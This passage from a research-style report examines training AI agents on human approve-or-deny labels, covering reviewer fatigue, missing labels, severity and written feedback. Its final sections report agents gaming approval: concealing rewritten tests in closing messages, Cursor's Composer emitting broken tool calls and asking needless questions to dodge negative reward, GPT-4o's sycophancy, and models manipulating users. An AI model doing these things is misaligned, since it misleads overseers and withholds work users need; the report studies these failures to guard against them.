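Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to justify making auto mode the default, which lets its agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

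### What an approval is worth as evidence

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well a yes or no indicates whether a command is dangerous. The estimate assumes that 1% of prompts are for dangerous commands, a share nobody has measured. It also combines the approval rate of real users with the catch rate of a different group, paid testers.

Of 10,000 prompts, 100 would then be dangerous, and people would on average approve 86.4 of these and deny 13.6. They would approve 9,700 prompts in total, so an approval would lower the probability that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 86.4/9,700, or about 0.9%. A denial would raise it to 13.6/300, or about 4.5%, so more than 95% of denials would be of safe commands. If people caught only 5% of dangerous commands after many prompts but still denied 3% of all prompts, a denial would raise the probability to only about 1.7%.

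In the terms used above, a is 86.4% and b is about 2.9%, which leaves 10.7% of the true difference between dangerous and safe commands. A company using these answers to teach an agent about danger would need at least 87 times as many labels as it would with perfect review. Training would also reward the agent for 86 of every 100 dangerous commands it proposed.

Users' answers to plans vary more than their answers to permission prompts, so each can carry about five times as much information. But a user may reject a plan because it is too slow or solves the wrong problem, so these labels mostly reflect concerns other than danger.

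### Approval fatigue in everyday work

People who face many requests tend to pay less attention to each one, which researchers call approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful review would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

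In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These checks may catch less than people believe, since few testers refused a dangerous command. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be approving out of tiredness.

Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the action would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

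Careful review of finished code may also weaken over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Reviewers approved the pull request in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest. Most other reviews contained only comments. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the drop was largest among reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

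The cause is uncertain. Agents may have started to write better code, which would raise approvals and leave reviewers with less to comment on. Yu and colleagues found some evidence against this. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, and reviewers who worked with several agents became more lenient towards most of them. Reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general, because approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell. But the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

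A company that trains on approve-or-deny labels should record when each reviewer gave them. If one engineer's approval rate rises from 50% to 65% in a month, a second engineer could review a sample of early and late runs in random order. If the second engineer approves early and late runs equally often, the first has probably become less strict.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer can't refuse a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and both the file name and the recipient look fine.

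To find out what helps, the researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned each volunteer to one of four kinds of prompt. The table also shows how much reviewing would provide as much information as one perfect label, estimated with the noise formula.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Labels equal to one perfect label | Time equal to one perfect label |
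|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 7.4 | 121 seconds |
| The exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 4.6 | 107 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 3.3 | 128 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 2.6 | 87 seconds |

Showing the full log prevented many unsafe approvals, but reading it took so long that an hour of reviewing yielded about as much as with the short description. Stating the consequence gave the best result per hour. But with only 20 people per prompt, the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance. Volunteers who saw an unsafe request every other time were probably more alert than developers who rarely see one.

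How a product asks for permission can matter even when it describes the action identically. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. Some participants reviewed every action individually, and others answered only the requests a model passed to them. A third group first wrote rules that allowed, forbade or required a prompt for each type of action.

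When asked about the seven unrequested actions, the first group approved 40%, the second 46% and the group with rules 67%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but usually approved the action when asked. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules.

Not all these approvals were mistakes. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they hadn't requested but may have welcomed. Whether a label is wrong depends on the standard, so the company should tell its engineers whether to approve any useful action or only those the task requires.

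### Actions that nobody labels or tries

A denied action never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the company might discover the 86 dangerous commands that people approved, because some would cause visible damage. But the 14 dangerous commands and 286 safe ones that people denied would look the same in the record. Overly strict reviewers therefore don't see the results of their mistakes, as overly lenient ones eventually do.

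The company could run a random sample of denied commands in an isolated copy of its system, where damage doesn't matter. This works for deleting files but not for sending an email to a customer. For emails and other actions that can't be tested this way, a second reviewer would have to judge the denial without seeing an outcome.

Other labels are missing because users have turned off the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The remaining labels come disproportionately from cautious users and from commands that users didn't trust enough to exempt.

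Yan's study shows how this can distort an approval rate. Participants with rules approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages (74%). But ten others had already forbidden access to private information and two had always allowed it, so these 12 never saw the prompt. Counting their rules as answers gives 19 approvals from 35 people, or 54%.

If the company decides which runs get reviewed, it can correct for missing labels. For example, if it reviews every run in which the agent changed a test and a random fifth of the rest, it should count each reviewed run from the second group five times when it calculates the overall approval rate. This works only if every kind of run has some chance of review, because weighting can't make up for a kind of run that nobody reviews.

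### Feedback that users volunteer

Volunteered feedback has a similar gap, because users decide when to give it. In the Qwen developers' data, complaints greatly outnumbered praise. Liu and colleagues, who had mixed results training chatbots on such feedback, labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations from two public collections. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

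Praise had different meanings in the two collections. In WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average. In LMSYS, where people came to test and compare models and often praised a chatbot for breaking its rules, requests that led to praise were of the lowest quality. A company that pools praise from several products should therefore check what each product's users were praising.

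Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint was more useful than just knowing that the user had complained. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original requests, either using the complaint or from scratch. Compared with training on the answers written from scratch, training on the answers that used the complaint helped Vicuna on a set of short questions but lowered its score on the harder WildBench questions. Mistral's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8 with feedback from WildChat. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

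Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute this pessimism and attribute it to how researchers measured success. They had a large model insert errors into good answers to 500 difficult requests, then asked the same model and a smaller one to improve the answers with and without feedback. Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one. In a smaller test, telling the models only that the answer was wrong still added 3.4 percentage points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one.

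The same pattern appeared with complaints from real conversations. However, AI judges often failed to recognise the improvement. When only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of real cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge tended to favour changes in style over factual corrections. Liu and colleagues also used automatic judges, so they may have underestimated the value of the feedback.

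But Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they didn't show that the feedback would help in training. In their main experiment, the complaint was always justified. From the real conversations, they kept only the feedback that another model classified as relevant to all users, which was about half. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic check on whether a real complaint had been resolved. The two papers are compatible if complaints contain useful information but need careful filtering. A company that tests an agent trained on user feedback should have people judge at least part of the results.

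### Training on wrong rewards

Several papers from 2025 suggested that wrong labels do little harm to reinforcement learning. In one, a model trained only on supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of the accuracy of a model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked that training data in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right.

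A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on wrong answers scored 9 points lower than the same model trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for presenting its answers in the expected format. Training it with random numbers as the reference answers made it worse than it was before training. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less damage, and a 10% share lowered the score by about 1.5 points.

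Many of these errors were easy for the model to learn because a copy of it had produced the wrong answers. During training, the model received 149% more reward on average from the wrong answers than from the correct ones. It became more confident in mistakes it already tended to make, rather than finding better solutions.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes, using BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and found and corrected errors in 372 (62%). Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A wrong reference answer causes every attempt at that problem to be misjudged in the same way, so these errors are more like a blind spot shared by all of a company's engineers than a reviewer's occasional lapse.

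The company's engineers approved 20% of the runs with rewritten tests and 77% of those with repairs, so training still favours repairs. But if they caught rewrites as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they would approve about 86% of the runs with rewritten tests. The agent would then learn to rewrite tests more often, and collecting more labels would strengthen the effect.

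### Correcting the rewards

If the company knows the error rates a and b, it can replace the reward r, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

On average, this equals the reward a perfect reviewer would give. With a = 0.2 and b = 0, an approval still counts as 1, but a denial counts as −0.25. A bad run's average reward is then 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, which is correct.

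If the error rates are the same for every run and the baseline is the average reward, this correction multiplies every update by the same number, as a higher learning rate would. It can change what the agent learns only if the company knows how the error rates differ between kinds of run. It also can't identify which labels are wrong.

Corrections of this kind have had mixed results in experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues corrected for the estimated error rates of existing reward models and improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Zhu and Kang tested a different correction using the true error rates, but it didn't consistently help with either artificial or human errors. They argue that such methods assume mistakes are independent, whereas real mistakes depend on the question.

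### Repeating and testing the reviews

Having several engineers review each run reduces random mistakes. If each engineer is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. By the noise formula, the company's 500 runs would then be worth about 314 perfect labels instead of 180. But this takes 1,500 reviews, and using them on 1,500 different runs would be worth 540 perfect labels. Repeated reviews make sense when the company can't get more runs, or when it needs a small, accurate set for testing.

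A majority vote doesn't help with faults that most reviewers overlook. To find these, the company can plant runs with known faults among the real ones, much as Anthropic swapped in a dangerous command. With 50 planted runs that contain a rewritten test, the company could measure a miss rate of 20% to within about 11 percentage points, which would take about six hours of reviewing. Some planted runs should come late in a session, to show how many reviews an engineer can do before attention drops. The company also needs planted runs without faults, because an engineer who denies everything would catch every bad run. It should leave all planted runs out of the training data. The results will cover only the kinds of faults the company planted.

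When the company knows that its engineers overlook a particular fault, it can save time by limiting the second review to approved runs that might contain that fault. A program can find the 150 runs in which the agent changed a test, and a second engineer can check the 30 that the first reviewers approved. At seven minutes each, this takes three and a half hours, compared with 58 hours to review all 500 runs again.

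## What a yes or no leaves out

Careful review can correct a wrong label, but even a correct label carries little information. When an engineer denies a run, the label doesn't record why, how much harm the run did, or whether a colleague would have approved it.

### One denial fits several rules

Suppose a disk fills up during a run and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old log files. An engineer denies the command. The engineer may want the agent never to delete files, to ask first, to use the company's clean-up script, or to delete only files that it created itself. All four rules fit this denial, and they would fit ten more like it equally well. To tell them apart, the engineer has to judge a different kind of action:

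| Rule the engineer has in mind | Agent asks, then deletes the logs | Agent deletes the logs with the script | Agent deletes its own temporary file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete files | No | No | No |
| Ask first | Yes | No | No |
| Use the clean-up script | No | Yes | No |
| Delete only its own files | No | No | Yes |

Each of these actions would be approved under only one rule, so a learner may need three more verdicts to work out which rule applies. If the human commented "ask me first", the learner would know immediately. Training can also make the extra verdicts harder to get, because denying one kind of deletion tends to make the agent less likely to try the others.

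A denial doesn't determine what the agent does instead, either. Suppose the agent would delete the logs with probability 0.6, abandon the task with probability 0.3, use the script with probability 0.06 and ask with probability 0.04. If training eliminates the deletion and keeps the other three probabilities in the same proportion, the agent will abandon the task 75% of the time and ask, as the engineer wanted, only 10% of the time.

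Run labels would partly correct this, because engineers would deny the abandoned tasks. Answers to permission prompts wouldn't help, because an agent that gives up proposes nothing for a person to refuse. A company that trains on those answers should therefore track how many tasks the agent finishes as well as how many of its actions people approve.

A capable model can sometimes work out the reason for a denial itself. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure but no training. On one set of tasks, which required specialist knowledge and had detailed grading criteria, models told only that they had failed went on to meet 34.4% of the requirements they had first missed. Models that tried again from scratch met 36.5%, so the bare verdict didn't help. With critiques from a model that knew the grading criteria, they met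 73.8%.

In programming, verdicts without explanations raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong model, by 17 to 26 percentage points compared with independent attempts. They made little difference to two weaker models. Yen and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet's ability to reason about why its code had failed. But an agent could not work out that this engineer prefers the clean-up script by reasoning about code.

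### A small fault and a disaster get the same label

Suppose the company is choosing between two versions of its agent. Reviewers approve 94% of version A's runs, and the other 6% have small faults that cost 1 unit each to put right. Reviewers approve 97% of version B's runs. Another 2.5% have small faults, and 0.5% destroy data at a cost of 100 units each. The expected costs per run are:

- version A: 0.06 × 1 = 0.06
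- version B: 0.025 × 1 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.525

A reward of 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial favours B, even though B does almost nine times as much harm as A. B would be the less harmful version only if destroying data counted as less than 7 units of harm. Collecting more labels would make the company more confident in the wrong choice, because about 750 reviews of each version would be enough to detect B's higher approval rate.

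Training on the labels has the same problem. With a baseline of 0.97, policy gradient gives every denied run of version B a weight of −0.97, whether the agent misnamed a variable or wiped a database. Small faults make up five-sixths of B's denials, so they get five-sixths of the negative weight.

If reviewers recorded severity by marking which of version B's denials involved lost data, the ceiling would rise only from 0.194 to 0.214 bits per run. Yet that extra 0.02 bits would reverse the choice between the two versions, because the earlier calculations count bits and don't measure how much each bit matters. The mark would also appear quickly, since 500 runs of version B have a 92% chance of including at least one that destroys data.

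### Reviewers with different standards

Suppose eight of the company's ten engineers build internal tools and two run the payment system. The agent often changes database tables without asking. The eight approve because each change saves them a minute, a benefit of 1 unit. The other two deny because a change can interrupt payments, an average loss of 20 units. If every engineer reviews the same number of these runs, the approval rate is 80%, but the average value of a run is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2 units.

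An approval predictor trained on these labels would learn the 80%. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data, which here is the reviewer's job. They study pairwise preferences and prove that a standard predictor, given enough data, ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance that an option beats the others. This ranking barely reflects how strongly people feel. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns to say less about a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other information.

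They also prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons aren't enough to identify the option with the highest average value. The ranking is correct, though, if the hidden influences add the same kind of random variation to every option. A reviewer who expects to be outvoted may also have a reason to exaggerate. For instance, a payments engineer could deny acceptable runs that touch the database to lower the score for all such runs.

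Anonymous labels can hide disagreement between reviewers. If eight of ten engineers always approve a certain kind of run and two never do, the labels look the same as if every engineer approved it 80% of the time. Names on the labels would show that the same two people keep denying it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes a related point about tasks with many steps, where each group of reviewers needs its own coherent standard. An agent that satisfies one group at step 5 and another at step 6 may produce a run that neither would approve.

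Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a predictor that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They used a public dataset in which people had judged half of the answer pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and left out which criterion applied to each pair. The predictor's ranges were wider on the mixed data than on either half alone, so it had detected the mixture. The researchers then tested it on pairs of answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. A standard predictor scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. The new one did so in 13.4% when it used the low end of each answer's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard predictor.

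Keeping each reviewer's labels separate doesn't guarantee a better model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three ways of training a classifier on posts labelled hateful, offensive or neither. On posts where the annotators disagreed, all three models predicted the majority label about 70% of the time. The model with a separate output for each annotator was less confident in its mistakes but the least accurate on these posts. It averaged its outputs at the end, which may have erased the minority views it had learned. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, methods that preserved disagreement made a reliable difference to the overall match between predictions and annotators in only 5 of 16 comparisons.

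Mixed standards may do less damage when a company only wants to compare models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two groups of annotators disagreed substantially about individual answers but ranked six models identically. However, the same amount of disagreement would have an 86% chance of changing a ranking of ten models.

The company should first ask whether its engineers ought to disagree. If nobody should change payment tables without asking, it can write down that rule and have everyone apply it. If the teams have different needs, it can give the predictor the team's name as an input. But the two payments engineers would contribute only about 100 of the 500 labels, fewer than the estimated 200 to 1,000 needed to change one habit.

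### Graded labels

An obvious remedy for lost severity is to replace the yes or no with a grade. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the once-per-run model of Chatterji and colleagues from two possible labels to K. The chance that a run receives grade i, from 0 to K − 1, is

P(grade = i | run) = e^(wᵢ·φ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ·φ)

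where φ is again the list of features of the run, and each grade now has its own list of weights wᵢ. The agent tries to maximise the expected grade. Apart from logarithms, the regret grows with the square root of the number of runs, as it does with binary labels. The bound also grows with K, so it doesn't show that more grades speed up learning.

In a simulation by Elahi and colleagues, an agent learned to collect three coins on an 8 × 8 grid and reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous square. Its feedback came as grades on a four- or six-level scale, and it learned more slowly when some grades were random. The researchers didn't train the same agent on binary labels, and a program supplied the grades, so the experiment can't show how much the extra levels help or how well people would use them.

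Replacing yes or no with grades captures severity only if the grades reflect how much harm each outcome does. Suppose the company gives 2 points for an approved run, 1 for a small fault and 0 for destroyed data. Version A averages 1.94 points and version B 1.965, so B still scores higher. With rewards of 0, −1 and −100 for the same outcomes, A scores higher. But one run that destroys data then counts as much as 100 small faults, and whether a batch happens to include such a run can determine the whole update. For faults this rare and harmful, an automatic block is safer than relying on training.

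People also use scales differently, so one engineer's 3 may be another's 4. The company could reduce this problem by defining each level by its consequences, such as "someone can undo this in minutes" and "nobody can undo this". Engineers would need to grade only the runs they deny. At five seconds each, the company's 200 denials would take about 17 minutes.

### Yes or no to named criteria

Another remedy keeps the yes-or-no label but asks a narrower question. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*RLBFF*, 2025) train a reward model to read a prompt, an answer and a criterion such as "code readability", and predict whether the answer meets the criterion. They argue that a yes or no is easier for people to apply consistently than a five-point scale, especially for a single quality. For example, few reviewers could tell a concise answer from a very concise one.

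The researchers couldn't find a suitable set of human verdicts, so they extracted verdicts from written comments. The comments were 50 to 250 words long and covered pairs of answers to 40,821 prompts, with up to three comments on each answer. A language model turned them into 1.2 million criteria, each with a verdict and a supporting quotation. The researchers discarded criteria that an answer had only partly met, and kept the rest only if every other annotator of that answer had raised something similar. About 100,000 criteria remained, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning.

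For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single overall verdict of helpful or unhelpful, which is close to an approve-or-deny label. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that measure how well a reward model recognises the better answer.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One overall yes or no | 79.9 | 71.4 |
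| Yes or no to named criteria | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Named criteria in training, but always "accuracy of information" in the test | 81.9 | 70.9 |

The last row suggests that much of the advantage came from telling the model which criterion mattered for each type of question. Without that help, named criteria did no better than the overall verdict on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench's programming questions, named criteria and the overall verdict both scored 70.4.

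The company could try this without long comments by asking engineers whether the agent completed the task, left valid tests alone, changed only what was necessary and asked before doing anything irreversible. If the four answers took 20 seconds per run, all 500 runs would take under three extra hours. The agent could then get credit for leaving the tests alone in the 80 runs where engineers denied a repair for some other reason. Engineers who disagree about approving a run may also agree on some of the facts, such as that the agent didn't ask first, even if only one of them minds.

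A fixed list misses faults that nobody anticipated, so the form should also keep the overall verdict. If engineers often deny runs that meet all four criteria, the list is incomplete.

### Written reasons

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a reason could reduce the difficulty of learning in an idealised problem. A learner must find a hidden sequence of L steps, with S options at each step. The table shows how their measure of difficulty grows, leaving out constants. The last column gives the result for five steps with ten options each.

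| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty | With L = 5 and S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step was right | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step was the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

Most of the reduction comes from locating the error, which an engineer can do by marking a step without writing anything. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by the same measure, feedback is never harder to learn from than a reward if it reveals at least as much about the reward. They assume that the learner can interpret the feedback and that it isn't misleading on average. The 100,000 figure also applies to a learner that, unlike a pretrained agent, has no idea which steps are plausible.

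Real comments often violate the first assumption. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) asked 26 people to teach an agent a hidden path across a grid. A language model converted each comment into labels for individual squares. Many people referred to things the agent couldn't know, as in "Follow the gray path until you reach the star". After four such comments, no agent had learned the path perfectly. When people first read short instructions on what the agent could understand, 25.5% of the agents learned it perfectly. No agent did so from four pairwise choices or from four exact scores for the whole path, although an exact score contains more information than a yes or no.

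The best evidence on language-model agents comes from *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), in which four models attempted customer-service and online-shopping tasks. A model at least as strong then reviewed the runs and, for each wrong action, wrote a critique and a better action. In training, the wrong action stayed in the text, followed by a message that it was wrong, and the agent learned to write the critique and then the better action. The agent received no critiques after training.

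Adding critiques raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over training on the better actions alone. It helped in all eight combinations of model and task, although one gain of 27.3 points pulls up the average, and the median was about 6. Training on critiques alone also beat training on the better actions alone, by 5 points on average, which suggests that an explanation can be more useful than a correction.

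The critic had information the agent lacked, including the right actions and the evaluation criteria. Without that information, the success rate fell by an average of 7.5 points. An engineer who knows the company's software has a similar advantage, but couldn't critique every wrong action in 16 runs of each task, as the model did. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test training on a yes or no for each run, so the 8.4-point gain isn't a gain over that method.

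### When words add little

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, did compare written feedback with scores and binary filtering. Their model learns to produce an answer y to a task x given the feedback c that the answer received:

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

Here π_ref is the original model and P(c | x, y) is the probability that answer y would receive feedback c. Suppose an agent repairs the program with probability 0.7 and rewrites the test with probability 0.3, and reviewers write "clean fix" on 60% of repairs and 10% of rewrites. An agent asked for a run that would earn "clean fix" should repair the program with probability (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 93%. The approach resembles Physical Intelligence's use of a "better" mark as an input for its robots, except that the input is a sentence.

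On a stored set of answers to mathematics problems, training on written feedback raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 28.8%. Imitating only the correct answers, as in filtered fine-tuning, raised it to 30.4%. When the models kept generating new answers during training, accuracy reached 38.7% with written feedback and 38.4% with GRPO on numerical scores. A language model supplied all the feedback, and accuracy was 2.5 points lower when it imitated casual users instead of expert reviewers. Mathematics is a hard test for written feedback because nearly all that matters is whether the answer is right. The same would be true of a coding task for which the company has reliable tests.

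Written feedback can also have side effects. Luo and colleagues asked their model for answers that would earn particular feedback. When that feedback included praise for conciseness, the answers became shorter and shorter and training became unstable.

The company doesn't have to pay for some written reasons, because users give them in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how probable each word of an answer is when the model is shown the user's reply and when it isn't. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less probable once the complaint is included, and training discourages only those words. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations improved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on all five measures, with its score for following instructions rising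 from 83.9% to 85.0%. The 4-billion-parameter version improved on two measures but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult prompts. These results are better than those of Liu and colleagues, who also trained on WildChat, perhaps because this method doesn't have to classify each reply or write a new answer.

### What the extra detail costs

The company's original reviews took about 58 hours. The table shows how much time each remedy would add if engineers supplied the detail during the review. The time for a full critique is how long annotators took to write feedback on a summary, and the other times are assumptions.

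| What engineers add | Time for each | Extra time in total | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severity grade on 200 denials | 5 seconds | 17 minutes | The reason |
| A one-sentence reason for 200 denials | 20 seconds | 1.1 hours | Often the severity |
| Four named criteria on 500 runs | 20 seconds | 2.8 hours | Faults not on the list |
| A full critique of 200 denials | 3 minutes | 10 hours | Little, if engineers write clearly |

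A plain yes or no is still better when the question has one clear meaning, such as whether a robot has inserted a memory card. It also suits products like Cursor's autocompletion, where few programmers would stop to explain a rejected suggestion. At a permission prompt, comments are better left optional, because requiring a sentence would turn a five-second answer into a 25-second one, and tired users might approve just to avoid writing it.

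For its finished runs, the company could leave the 300 approvals as they are and ask for a severity grade and one sentence on each of the 200 denials. This would add less than an hour and a half to the 58 hours.

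## Agents that learn to win approval

Reasons and severity grades help only if reviewers can see what the agent did. Training on approval can make this harder to see, because it reinforces whatever behavior came before an approval. That includes good work, but also flattery and final messages that leave out a fault. An agent can also get fewer denials by avoiding work that a reviewer might deny.

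### Why hidden faults can pay

Suppose a share q of the agent's runs deserve approval and reviewers approve all of them. Reviewers also approve a share m of the bad runs, because they miss the fault. The approval rate is then

q + (1 − q)m

Training can raise the approval rate through better work (a higher q) or through faults that are harder to spot (a higher m). If m is 20%, raising q by ten points adds 8 points to the approval rate. Raising m by ten points adds 1 point when 90% of runs are good, but 9 points when 10% are good. Hiding faults therefore raises approval most on tasks that the agent usually fails.

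All of this can happen without the agent intending it. Suppose that in half of the company's 150 runs with a rewritten test, the agent discloses the rewrite in its closing message, and engineers miss 3 of those 75 rewrites. In the other half, the agent reports only that all tests pass, and engineers miss 27. With the policy-gradient weights used earlier (+0.4 for an approval, −0.6 for a denial), the disclosed rewrites have a total weight of 3 × 0.4 − 72 × 0.6 = −42, and the undisclosed ones 27 × 0.4 − 48 × 0.6 = −18. Training makes both less common, but the total weight against the disclosed ones is more than twice as large. The rewrites that remain will more often be the kind engineers overlook, so the 20% miss rate the company measured at the start will be too low.

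### Cursor's Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to avoid denials in two ways that its developers didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues describe its training cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. As with Cursor's autocompletion, the cycle has to be short to keep the data on-policy. Cursor also needs a lot of data because users' reactions are a noisy signal.

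In a live comparison, this training improved Composer 1.5 modestly. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay fell by 10.3%.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in the right format. The first problem was that Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. This can happen under Cursor's weights. On a task with a 30% chance of approval, a genuine attempt has an average weight of 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, while a discarded one has zero. Training therefore lowers the probability of genuine attempts, and some of that probability shifts to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

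The second problem was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, and it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Nothing in the reward made another question a worse choice than an edit. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

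Avoiding risky requests in this way can raise an agent's score on a measure of quality. Suppose an agent gets 70 easy requests, on which 90% of its edits survive, and 30 risky ones, on which 40% survive. If it edits every time, 75 of its 100 edits survive. If it answers the risky requests with questions, 63 of its 70 edits survive, so the survival rate rises from 75% to 90% while users get less finished work. This is another reason to track finished tasks as well as approvals.

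### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the increase in sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment. It didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too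 much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Trials of this kind measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this one partly tested the model on what it had been trained to maximise. A company that trains on approval needs at least one measure of quality that doesn't come from the same people's approval.

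### Models that targeted susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already reported more extreme behaviour from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, in repeated rounds of KTO. Other language models played the users and supplied the labels.

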